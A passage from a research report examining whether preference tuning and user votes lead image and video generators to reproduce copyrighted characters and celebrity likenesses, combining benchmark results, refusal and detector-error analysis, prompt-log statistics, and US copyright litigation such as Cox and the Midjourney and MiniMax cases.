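| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| VideoFusion (video) | 28.3 | 0.68 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 0.79 |

These are averages over three runs with the character's name in the prompt and no protective measures, some of which the researchers also tested.

Wang, Chen and colleagues found much higher rates in *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* (2025), with detailed results in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*. They tested Spider-Man, Iron Man, the Hulk, Mario, Batman and Superman, and five people judged whether each image resembled the intended character. When the prompt named the character, the judges saw a resemblance in nearly every image. The lowest rate was 83%, for the Hulk in one version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

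The choice of characters probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, since these six are among the most famous in the world. The tasks also differed, because Wang's judges knew which character to look for, whereas GPT-4V had to notice a character without being told which one to expect. Wang and colleagues call their result an infringement rate, but the judges assessed only resemblance.

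### When the prompt leaves out the name

The plumber example used throughout this report is a real case. In the 50-character study by He and colleagues, most generators drew Mario when asked for a generic video-game plumber. Using other prompts that left out the characters' names, Playground v2.5 drew between 14 and 30 of the 50 characters. The most effective of these prompts produced about as many characters as the names themselves did.

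Wang and colleagues found large differences between generators. The averages below give equal weight to the six characters.

| Generator | Average resemblance, name omitted | Mario, name omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 93% | 95% |
| Stable Video Diffusion 1.1 | 77% | 86% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 73% | 83% |
| DALL-E 3 on Microsoft Designer | 73% | 45% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 62% | 6% |
| DALL-E 3 on ChatGPT | 56% | 35% |
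| Stable Diffusion XL | 54% | 10% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 32% | 13% |

The comparison isn't entirely even because the researchers had to give the Stable Diffusion models shorter prompts to fit their length limit. They also made only 20 images per character for each commercial generator, so one image can move a character's rate by five percentage points.

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. The team, mostly from Sony AI, tested 14 generators in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts covering 201 celebrities, characters and logos. On average, about 50% of prompts that named the subject led to recognizable output, compared with 27% to 28% of prompts that didn't.

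That 27% does not measure the rate of unrequested reproduction, because in all three studies a language model wrote most of the prompts that contained no name, each aimed at a particular character or person. Hoag and colleagues use these prompts to represent inadvertent generation, but also say that the prompts simulate attempts to get around safeguards. Many clearly refer to a specific character, so they count as requests under the definition used here. The plumber and the T-shirt are better examples of unrequested reproduction, but nobody has measured how often a broad sample of such generic prompts produces someone recognizable.

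Still, the results show that known characters would often appear among the images that tuning could reward. Ban and colleagues sampled 24 images per prompt. If a prompt produced a known character 27% of the time, a group of that size would include six or seven such images on average.

### How refusals change the rates

Hoag and colleagues tested complete services where they could, including any filters around the model. Their main figure is the share of all prompts that produced recognizable output, so a refusal counts the same as a harmless image. The last column below is that figure divided by the share of prompts the generator didn't refuse.

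| Generator | Prompts refused | Recognizable output, all prompts | Recognizable output, prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| Stable Image Core | 1% | 42% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 41% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 48% |
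| Stable Image Ultra | 1% | 38% | 38% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| OpenAI DALL-E 3 | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 34% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 22% |

Titan has one of the lowest overall rates, but it refused half the prompts. The images it did return were recognizable about as often as those from FLUX.1-dev, which refused nothing. DALL-E 3 refused few prompts and still has the lowest rate in the last column. This may be because OpenAI's service rewrites prompts before passing them to the generator.

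Refusals also depend on the subject. The Amazon and Runway generators refused about 80% of prompts that contained a name. Most of the ones they accepted were for company logos, which they almost never refused. DALL-E 3 refused logos more often than any other subject, at 24%. The services report only that content moderation blocked a request, so some refusals may have been unrelated to characters or likenesses.

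### Why celebrities appear less often

Celebrities had the lowest rate of recognizable output in the Sony AI test, even though celebrity prompts had the second-lowest refusal rate, after logos. Without the name, 7% to 8% of celebrity prompts led to recognizable output, compared with 47% to 48% for superheroes and villains.

Refusals can't fully explain this pattern, because models that refused nothing also showed it. FLUX.1-dev produced recognizable output on only 1% to 4% of celebrity prompts that omitted the name, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 6% to 15%. Hoag and colleagues point out that some of their celebrity prompts were rather generic. A written description can identify a superhero by costume, but the same description can fit many actors. Developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or trained models to avoid generating their faces.

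In a few examples chosen for illustration, the generators produced the actor Daniel Craig's likeness for 19 of 56 prompts and refused 7. They produced Wonder Woman for 40 of 56, even though they refused 15. These examples mix prompts with and without names, but they fit the overall pattern. A low rate for celebrities therefore doesn't mean that raters dislike famous faces or that tuning has suppressed them.

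### What the detector's errors do to the figures

Hoag and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, an open model that answers questions about images, to decide whether each output was recognizable. On 14,809 test images, the model was right 67.7% of the time and had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, of 71.3%. These figures imply that it caught about 86% of the images that showed the intended subject and wrongly flagged about 48% of those that didn't.

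The detector's false-alarm rate must have been much lower than 48% in the main test. At that rate, it would have flagged nearly half of all images even if none showed anyone recognizable, but it flagged far fewer on prompts without names. The images used to measure the 48% rate may have been unusually hard. Some of the false alarms may also have been correct detections, because the annotators checked for one intended subject while the detector looked for any known character, celebrity or logo.

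We therefore can't correct the published rates with the error rates from the test images, but we can see how much the errors might matter. If the detector catches 86% of recognizable images and has a false-alarm rate $f$, an observed rate $p$ implies a true rate of

$$t = \frac{p-f}{0.86-f}$$

If we ignore refusals, an observed rate of 27% means a true rate of 31% with no false alarms, 22% if the false-alarm rate $f$ is 10%, and 11% if $f$ is 20%. The detector tends to give false alarms, so the two lower figures are more plausible than 31%. Comparisons between generators are safer because the same detector was used for all of them, but small differences could still come from how clearly each generator draws.

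### Fame, training data and taste

In the Sony AI test, more popular subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, even though the services refused requests for the more popular ones slightly more often. Preference tuning could produce this gap if raters reward characters they know, but a generator without preference tuning should show one too, because famous characters and people appear in more training images. Verma and colleagues found that when a prompt names a person, likeness improves as the number of training images grows.

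Hoag and colleagues warn that their detector probably recognizes famous subjects more reliably than less popular ones, which would exaggerate the gap. False positives could instead shrink the ratio by adding a similar amount to both groups. A language model also chose the less popular subjects, so even these were well known enough for it to list.

The memorized shop images show that repetition alone can be enough for a generator to reproduce an image, since a room with a yellow chair has no fans to vote for it. These templates could also serve as the frequent but unknown design in the experiment proposed earlier to separate typicality bias from a recognition bonus.

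Another approach would be to match characters by how often they appear in the training data and compare those that raters like with those they don't. Stable Diffusion v1.5 would suit this test because its training data is public and Verma and colleagues have developed a way to count subjects in it. Mannering and colleagues have shown that researchers can tune this model against a reward model.

### Whether heavily tuned generators stand out

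Playground v2.5's developers tuned it for aesthetic quality. If that kind of tuning strongly favored known characters, we might expect the model to lead the 50-character test. It drew 30.3 characters, fewer than Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd IF but more than PixArt-α, which is mild evidence against a large effect on requested characters. Those prompts all included the character's name, so the result can't rule out an effect on generic prompts.

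Midjourney stands out, with an average resemblance of 93% when the prompt left out the character's name. Its users choose among its images, and Ma and colleagues treated those choices as votes when they built HPSv3. But that doesn't show how Midjourney's own developers used such choices, and its training data could explain the result just as well. Stable Diffusion v1.5, which predates the main public preference datasets, had the lowest average in the same test, but it is also the oldest and weakest of the image generators tested. When a prompt describes Iron Man in detail, a better generator will draw a more recognizable Iron Man even if nobody has rewarded it for drawing famous characters.

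Differences between related versions of the same model show that factors other than preference tuning can change the result. SDXL-Turbo is a version of Stable Diffusion XL that its developers retrained to work in fewer steps. When the prompt omitted the character's name, SDXL-Turbo's resemblance rate was 79% for Batman, compared with 51% for the original, and 6% for Mario, compared with 10%. Two services that used a generator named DALL-E 3 also differed, averaging 73% on Microsoft Designer and 56% on ChatGPT. That difference is larger than most of the gaps one might attribute to preference tuning.

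## What users ask for and what image products reward

When a prompt asks for Darth Vader, votes mostly reward images for following the prompt, so what a generator can learn from votes depends on what people ask for. Nobody seems to have published a count of the prompts in the main preference datasets that name a character or a real person, but several collections give partial figures.

### How often prompts name someone

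*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 14 million images that people made with Stable Diffusion on its public Discord server. Over 65,000 (about 0.5%) came from prompts containing "Donald Trump" and over 48,000 (about 0.3%) from prompts containing "Joe Biden". Female celebrities were also common, though less so than artists and influential politicians. The share for all real people must therefore be higher than the share for these two men, but the researchers give no total, and no count for fictional characters.

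DiffusionDB's users were early enthusiasts, and a few were very active. The median user wrote 62 prompts and the most active wrote 19,556, according to *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023).

The same analysis identified pairs of words that appear together more often than chance would predict. In DiffusionDB, the three strongest pairs were Donald Trump, Emma Watson and Joe Biden, and the top 20 also included Star Wars and League of Legends. In Midjourney prompts from June and July 2022, the top 20 contained no politicians, actors or characters. Most were names of artists, photographers and film directors, such as Norman Rockwell and Wes Anderson, whom people usually name to get a style. These rankings don't measure how common a name is, because a rare name can outrank a common one if its two words nearly always appear together. A character with a one-word name,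 such as Pikachu, would make the list only if people regularly paired it with the same word.

*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* also lists the prompts that the most users entered. Forty-four users entered "among us", the title of a video game, and 19 asked for Anakin Skywalker vacuuming a beach. But 69 entered only "cat", a prompt that could produce Garfield even though the user didn't ask for him. The median prompt was much longer, at 26 terms.

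*Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) sorted the descriptive terms in prompts from February 2024 into 81 topics. One covers anime, cosplay and characters, and others cover male and female names. People evidently kept asking for characters, although a list of topics doesn't show how often.

Pick-a-Pic is more directly relevant because it contains votes. *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) shows that the public record of each vote includes the prompt, so anyone could count the names. The developers also set aside 1,000 prompts from 1,000 different users for validation and testing, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. If 10% of those prompts included someone's name, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

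The way the app collects votes could give named characters more influence than their share of prompts. The winning image stays on screen and is compared with a new one, so one good image of Darth Vader can win many votes in a row. The training data averages about 16 votes per prompt. When Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, they gave less weight to each vote on a prompt that had many, which limits the influence of a fan who keeps voting on one prompt. A developer who tunes a generator directly on the raw pairs would have to add a similar correction.

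Arena sorted over 4 million prompts from its image leaderboard into seven overlapping categories. About 43% ask for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 10% for 3D images. None of the categories is for named characters or real people, so a request for Darth Vader could fall under portraits, photorealism or cartoons.

The prompts developers use for tuning can differ from the ones people vote on. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 training prompts from Arena's logs after filtering out personal information and checking each prompt by hand "to avoid any legal issues". They don't explain what they removed, but such a check could exclude many requests for characters. Arena's later recipe explicitly allowed widely recognizable names. In that recipe, Ban and colleagues also classed 2,405 of 10,000 prompts as open, like the one for a cat in red moccasins, so the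 penalty for unrequested additions didn't apply to them.

A rival leaderboard is even weaker evidence of what users want. According to Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, its prompts come from a curated set, and screened evaluators vote on the results. It samples prompts evenly across ten uses, including animation and gaming, so the test's design determines that category's share.

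### How many votes could reward a requested character

Suppose that 10% of votes are on prompts that name a character or person. A vote can most clearly reward drawing the subject when only one of the two images shows it recognizably. In the Sony AI test, about half of the prompts with names led to recognizable output. If each image independently has a 50% chance of showing the subject, exactly one will show it in half of the pairs. Up to 5% of all votes could then reward a generator for drawing the subject, or 250,000 of the roughly 5 million votes behind Arena's reward model. If only 2% of votes were on such prompts, the total would be at most 50,000.

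The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high. All generators can draw certain characters and none can draw others, so often both images from a prompt will show the character or neither will. But the calculation leaves out votes between two images that both show a character such as Darth Vader, where voters can still reward the closer likeness.

Arena voters don't always choose the image that follows the prompt more closely. Ban, Xie and colleagues tested 11 generators on long, demanding prompts, using checklists of what each prompt requested. Recraft V4 came fourth and Hunyuan Image 3.0 came tenth, but on Arena's public leaderboard Hunyuan ranked 15th and Recraft 29th. When the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score higher on HPSv3, its score rose by 33% while its faithfulness to prompts fell by about 14%. A generator tuned that way might become worse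 at drawing the characters people request.

The claim about unrequested characters depends on whether these votes affect prompts that don't name anyone. A reward model scores an image together with its prompt, so it could learn to favor Darth Vader only when someone asks for him. A cruder model might learn that pictures like this tend to win and score them higher for every prompt. Researchers could test for this by training one reward model on a sample of all the votes and another on the same number of votes from prompts that don't name anyone. The numbers need to match because the amount of data also affects a reward model. If the first model gave Darth Vader a larger advantage on a prompt for "a villain in a cape", votes on prompts that name someone would be influencing prompts where nobody asked for him.

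### Midjourney's ratings and the studios' allegations

Midjourney has invited users to rank pairs of images ahead of new versions. It also uses each person's rankings and likes to build a personalization profile, which steers later images toward that person's taste. Version 7, released in April 2025, turned personalization on by default. The company hasn't published enough about its training to show how much these rankings and likes change the underlying model.

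Personalization could make known characters more common even if users have no overall preference for them. In the earlier example, the base model draws Mario for 30% of plumber prompts. Suppose half of the users like seeing him and half dislike it equally, with b/β at 1 and −1. Tuning on everyone's votes leaves him at 30%, because the preferences cancel out. If each person instead gets a model tuned to their own taste, Mario appears 54% of the time for the first group and 14% for the second, or 34% overall. It is debatable whether he is still "unrequested" when the prompt doesn't mention him but the user has chosen images of him before.

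Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* alleges that Midjourney publicly displays and distributes images of their characters and uses such images to promote the service and attract subscribers. The studios also allege that Midjourney ignored their requests to stop. They say it already blocks some violence and nudity and could similarly reject prompts for their characters or screen the resulting images. According to the complaint, the company has millions of subscribers and made $300 million in the previous year.

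In its August 2025 answer, Midjourney denied infringement and argued that its training was fair use. It also said people can have legitimate reasons to make images of popular characters, such as fan art, experimentation and social commentary.

If the allegations about promotion are true, they suggest that Midjourney expected famous characters to attract customers. They are not evidence that tuning made the model draw those characters more often, because a company can advertise with pictures of Darth Vader without changing its model. The complaint's opening examples also come from prompts that ask for Darth Vader and the Minions, so they show the model reproducing characters on request.

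Midjourney's public gallery could affect tuning if the company trains on the likes its pictures receive. Someone who likes a picture may not have written its prompt and may just enjoy seeing a familiar character. Such a like would reflect a preference for the character more purely than a vote from someone who had asked for that character. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to know which images Midjourney shows, how often users like them, and whether the company trains on those likes.

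### Characters and people on Sora

OpenAI launched its Sora app on September 30, 2025. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) describes it as a social network for AI-generated videos, with a feed of ten-second clips that users could like, comment on and remix. A feature called cameos let people put a generated likeness of themselves or a friend into a video, and *Dream machine* (2026) says it worked for anyone the user had a clip of. Early videos showed well-known characters such as SpongeBob SquarePants and Pikachu. OpenAI's protections for celebrities who hadn't opted in didn't cover historical figures or celebrities who had died.

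At first, rights holders who didn't want their characters on Sora had to opt out. On October 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would get more detailed control, similar to the opt-in system for likenesses. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, though not the faces or voices of its actors. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app, and the Disney agreement also ended.

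The app had over 164,000 downloads within 72 hours, according to *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, and *Dream machine* reports a million within five days. If both figures are right, most of the first million downloads came around the time of Altman's announcement or after it. These figures don't suggest that the new policy reduced demand, but they are a poor test because new controls take time to have an effect, people needed an invitation to use the app, and a download doesn't show what someone makes afterward. A fair comparison would track how many videos each user made before and after the restrictions, and how many of those showed known characters.

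Even a sharp fall in use after the restrictions would show only that people had wanted the characters. They could have asked for Pikachu by name, and the feed could have spread the most popular results, without any change to the model's weights. Blocking those requests would then make the app less appealing without undoing any effect of tuning. To test that effect, researchers would have to compare the model before and after tuning, with the same filters on both versions. Sora 2 was available through a developer API as well as the app, so they could have separated some effects of the product from those of the model, but they would still have needed a version from before preference tuning.

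### Whether refusing a character costs votes

Text chatbots seem to lose votes when they refuse. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and found a significant penalty for refusals on ethical grounds. Pasch trained a classifier on hand-labeled examples to separate these refusals from cases where a model lacked the ability or information to help. The penalty for refusing to make an image could be larger, since the voter has nothing to look at. It could also be zero if the leaderboard discards those votes.

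The major image leaderboards don't clearly document how they handle refusals. Arena's leaderboard policy, last updated on April 30, 2026, has no rule on them. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings, but it doesn't mention refusals. Artificial Analysis's published methodology doesn't mention them either.

Whether a leaderboard counts or drops matchups with refusals could change its rankings. Suppose 10% of prompts name a character or person and a service refuses 80% of those, about the rate for Amazon's and Runway's generators in the Sony AI test. The service would then refuse in 8% of its matchups. If voters always pick the rival's image in those cases, and the service wins half of the rest, its overall win rate is 46%. That puts it about 28 Elo points below an equally good generator that never refuses. By comparison, the tuned Ideogram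 4 from Ban and colleagues led all other open models by 19.5 points. If the leaderboard drops the refused matchups, refusing doesn't lower the service's score.

If voters penalize refusals, that could influence products even if developers never train on the votes. Arena lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously, and gives them the results and conversation data. A developer who releases the version with the highest score may choose the one that refuses fewer requests for characters, and so reproduces them more often.

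Substitutions may affect reward model training more than refusals do. A refusal produces no image to score, so developers would presumably leave it out. But some services draw a different character instead of refusing. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) includes instructions for rewriting DALL·E prompts to replace a copyrighted character with "a specific different character". If someone asks for Mario and one generator draws him while another draws a substitute, the voter will probably choose Mario. The dataset then records an ordinary preference for one picture over another, even though the losing generator did what its developer wanted.

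## Copyright and trademark law on generated characters

If tuning makes a generator draw Mario more often, the extra pictures are a legal problem only if making or using them infringes a right. Copyright and trademark law use different tests for infringement. Whether raters liked the picture doesn't matter under either test, but a company's reasons for tuning its model could affect whether it is liable and how much it has to pay.

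### When a character has its own copyright

US law protects some characters separately from the films, comics or games in which they appear. The leading test comes from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a man who sold replicas of the Batmobile. A character qualifies if it:

1. has physical as well as conceptual qualities,
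2. is developed well enough that people recognize it as the same character wherever it appears, and
3. is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression.

The Batmobile passed because it kept its bat-like look and its role as Batman's crime-fighting car, even though its design had changed many times. In 2020 the same court refused protection to the Moodsters, five color-coded creatures that each stood for an emotion, partly because their names and appearance had changed too much between versions. In 2025 it also refused protection to Eleanor, the Ford Mustang from *Gone in 60 Seconds*.

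Mario would almost certainly qualify for copyright protection as a character, since he has had the same cap, moustache and overalls for decades. But Nintendo doesn't own the idea of a plumber who jumps over pipes, because copyright protects only expression. Protection also expires, so anyone may now copy Mickey Mouse as he appeared in 1928, though not the features Disney added in films still under copyright. A detector that flags every picture of Mickey will therefore flag some lawful ones.

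### How courts judge similarity

To prove infringement, an owner must show that the defendant copied the character and that the result is substantially similar to what copyright protects. Someone who independently invents a lookalike doesn't infringe, but a company that trained its generator on pictures of Mario will struggle to argue that a lookalike was created independently.

The Ninth Circuit judges similarity in two steps. In the extrinsic test, the court sets aside unprotected elements, such as stock ideas, and compares the specific expression that remains. The second, intrinsic test is whether an ordinary observer would find the two works similar in their total concept and feel. Only the intrinsic test resembles what human annotators do when they decide whether a generated image shows a known character.

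If a user asks for Mario by name and gets a clear picture of him, the image passes both tests. This is true even if the scene is new, because the owner also controls new works based on the character. The maker would need a license or a defense such as fair use.

If the user typed only "video-game plumber" and got the same picture, it would be just as similar to Mario. Copyright infringement doesn't require intent, so a user who had never heard of Mario could still infringe by publishing the image. A court could reduce the minimum statutory damages from $750 to $200 if the user had no reason to know that they were infringing. The fact that the prompt doesn't name Mario matters more in deciding who made the copy.

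A generic plumber with a red shirt, a wrench and a moustache doesn't infringe, because those are stock elements. A stout man with a red cap, blue overalls and a big moustache is a harder case. He might remind most people of Mario even without the letter M on his cap, and a court would have to decide whether that combination of features is protected expression. It couldn't decide this from the rates of recognizable output reported earlier.

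The studios suing the Chinese company MiniMax allege that its outputs often added background elements, costumes and accessories that the user hadn't specified, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). Those details, like Mario's red cap, must come from the model.

### Who makes the copy

Direct infringement means making, displaying or distributing the copy yourself, while secondary liability means being responsible for someone else's infringement. When a user types a prompt and a company's servers generate an image of Darth Vader, it isn't obvious whether the user or the company made the picture.

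Courts generally require volitional conduct for direct infringement, meaning that the defendant must have caused the copying, not merely run a system that others used to copy. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit looked for evidence that Zillow had exercised control beyond the general operation of its website, selected the material, or instigated the copying. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* notes that Midjourney may present itself as a passive tool that responds to users, and that the claim over training is stronger because users had no part in the training.

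A developer's defense that it only supplies a passive tool is strongest when the user requests the character. A photocopier company doesn't infringe when a customer copies a comic book, and someone who types "Darth Vader" has also decided what to copy. But a user who types "video-game plumber" hasn't chosen Mario. If Mario appears, the company's choices of training data, reward and filters contributed more to the result than the user did. The developer could reply that nobody at the company chose Mario either.

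The studios' complaints include prompts that don't identify a character. According to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, Disney and Universal allege that a bare-bones prompt of this kind can return a protected character. Warner Bros. cites "classic comic book superhero battle", which produced Superman and other DC characters.

Lawyers disagree about how much blame belongs to users. In Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), Randall McCarthy argues that a generated image may be only a step toward a user's finished work, which might not infringe. Robert Rosenberg answers that Midjourney creates the work itself and sells access to that ability. They also discussed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. The law poorly suits a company whose own model draws the picture, though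 Midjourney has claimed its protection.

In a related defense, Nanonoble, MiniMax's Singapore affiliate, argued that Disney had generated 52 of the disputed videos itself and that an owner can't infringe its own copyright, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). Loeb & Loeb report that the judge accepted the studios' samples as plausible evidence that the service readily produces infringing images when prompted. At trial, the studios may still need evidence of what ordinary users made.

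Midjourney sought the studios' prompts to learn how much effort it took to generate the images in their complaint. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that the studios agreed to hand over the prompts behind those images, along with the other images those prompts produced at the time. They refused to hand over the prompts they had left out of the complaint, and a magistrate judge sided with them in June 2026. Without the failed attempts, nobody can calculate how often the studios' prompts produced a character. The complaints therefore show that Midjourney can draw these characters, but they provide little evidence of how often it does so when users haven't asked for them.

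### Secondary liability after the Cox ruling

Even if users do the copying, the studios can try to hold the company responsible. Vicarious liability applies to a company that can control the infringement and profits directly from it, whatever its intent. Contributory liability, which the Supreme Court narrowed in March 2026, requires intent.

*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned Cox, an internet provider. Over about two years, record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that its subscribers were sharing copyrighted music, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement through specific acts or that its service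 has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough to make a provider liable.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting contributory liability to these two routes. She would have kept the common-law rule on aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent when someone knows that a result is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. Cox would not have been liable under that rule either, because it couldn't tell which member of a household had downloaded a song. An image service, by contrast, can record both the prompt and the picture.

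Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between selling a product once and providing a service continuously. The maker of a video recorder can do nothing about a customer who later copies films with it, but a service provider can cut off a customer who infringes. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, also criticize the majority's reasoning but think the decision is good on balance, because the law had been confused and the new standard is relatively workable.

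Trial courts have already allowed some claims against technology companies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a suit against NVIDIA, whose toolkit for building language models allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit as a whole had many lawful uses. The judge considered the scripts alone, found it plausible that they had no lawful use, and let the claim proceed. In another case, a photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 takedown notices. The judge distinguished Twitter from Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement.

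The photographer's case could help Disney and Universal, who say Midjourney ignored their letters, but it is in some tension with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge and inaction aren't enough for contributory infringement. The *New York Times* and the *Daily News* chose not to litigate the question and agreed to drop their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to users' infringement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

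### Why the claims against MiniMax survived

MiniMax runs Hailuo AI, an image and video generator that it advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket." Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax in September 2025, with unusually direct evidence of it inducing infringement. *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's promotions featured clips of the studios' characters and that it sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park."

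On May 22, 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. He found that the complaint identified dozens of well-known characters that met the *Towle* standard. He also held that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement in both training and outputs, and that the targeted advertising was enough to plead contributory liability. MiniMax's parent company had argued that US courts had no authority over it, but the judge found that its application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough for the case to continue.

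The ruling shows that an inducement claim against an AI company can survive after *Cox* when the company has used the characters in its advertising. It doesn't establish that MiniMax infringed, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

### Whether votes could show intent

No court appears to have ruled on whether preference tuning is evidence of intent. Much would depend on what the developer knew and did. If a company trains a reward model on millions of general votes without checking for characters, and the model learns to score outputs showing Mario higher, that preference is an unplanned side effect. *Cox* makes it hard to treat such a side effect as encouragement. Users also never see the reward model, so it can't be a means of persuading them to infringe.

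The case would be stronger if employees had found that images of protected characters win more votes, discussed the commercial benefit and deliberately kept the effect. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court treated a file-sharing company's planned advertisements as evidence of its purpose, whether or not any users had seen them. Internal messages about tuning could also be evidence of purpose, but they probably wouldn't be enough without evidence of an act that encouraged users, since *Cox* requires encouragement "through specific acts."

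A developer might also design a reward specifically for drawing famous characters well. A character's owner could draw on the NVIDIA case to argue that this one component has no lawful use. That argument would be difficult because the same reward could improve licensed images, parodies and images of characters whose copyright has expired.

Inducement is also hard to apply to characters the user didn't request. Someone who wanted an original plumber and got Mario wasn't persuaded to copy him. Evidence that tuning raised the rate of such images would be more useful for a direct infringement claim, where it could help show that the company, not the user, caused the copying. Direct infringement doesn't require intent, but willfulness raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. Because these damages are set per work and not per image, generating twice as many images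 of Mario wouldn't double them.

Preference votes may be most relevant to vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not address. The appeals court in that case rejected vicarious liability because nothing showed that people subscribed to Cox, or paid it more, for the chance to infringe. Preference data could help show that protected characters do attract customers to a generator. The attorney Yelena Ambartsumian told Bloomberg Law that Midjourney obviously doesn't want filters because its users like recognizable characters. Her view would be supported if Midjourney users strongly favored those characters in their rankings, though people can like a picture without paying for it.

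The same records could help a defendant. A developer that checked its reward model for a bias toward known characters and removed that bias would have evidence that it tried to prevent infringement.

### Midjourney's defenses

Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in September 2025, and the court combined the case with Disney and Universal's in November. According to *When AI Draws Batman*, Midjourney's answer to Warner listed seven defenses, including fair use, licensed use and "unclean hands," the claim that the plaintiff itself acted wrongly.

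Fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market. To defend its training, Midjourney relies on two 2025 rulings about language models, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges found training on books highly transformative. Those precedents fit Midjourney's case imperfectly. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't claim that the model's outputs infringed, and the judge said the case would have been different if they had. In *Kadrey*, the judge stressed that Meta won because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence.

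Outputs are harder to defend as fair use than training is. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that when a commercial use has much the same purpose as the original, that weighs against fair use unless the use has some other justification. A plain picture of Batman could compete with images that Warner licenses, while a parody would have a better defense. A court could therefore find that training was fair use and some outputs were not. Midjourney defends its training by saying that it learns general patterns and techniques from its data, as an artist would. Evidence that tuning favored protected characters might weaken that defense.

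Midjourney also argues that the studios do what they accuse it of doing. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports its claim that if the studios train models on other people's work, this is powerful evidence that the industry considers the practice fair. In June, the magistrate judge allowed only limited discovery into the studios' use of AI, and Midjourney asked for a review. At an August hearing, a federal judge questioned those limits and suggested that the studios' practices could be relevant to licensing markets and fair use, according to *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (Daily Journal, 2026).

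In July 2026, Midjourney cited *Cox* in asking Judge John Kronstadt to reject the contributory infringement claim, arguing that neither lawsuit alleges affirmative encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Warner points to Midjourney's public gallery as such promotion. The gallery is less explicit than MiniMax's sponsored tutorials, so the MiniMax ruling doesn't decide whether it counts. The motion was still pending in mid-October, and the direct infringement claims will continue even if Midjourney wins it.

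### Whether discovery could reach preference data

A September 2026 order gives the studios unusually broad access to Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the image and video datasets used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model to cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The copy must include captions, metadata and any embeddings Midjourney kept. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing.

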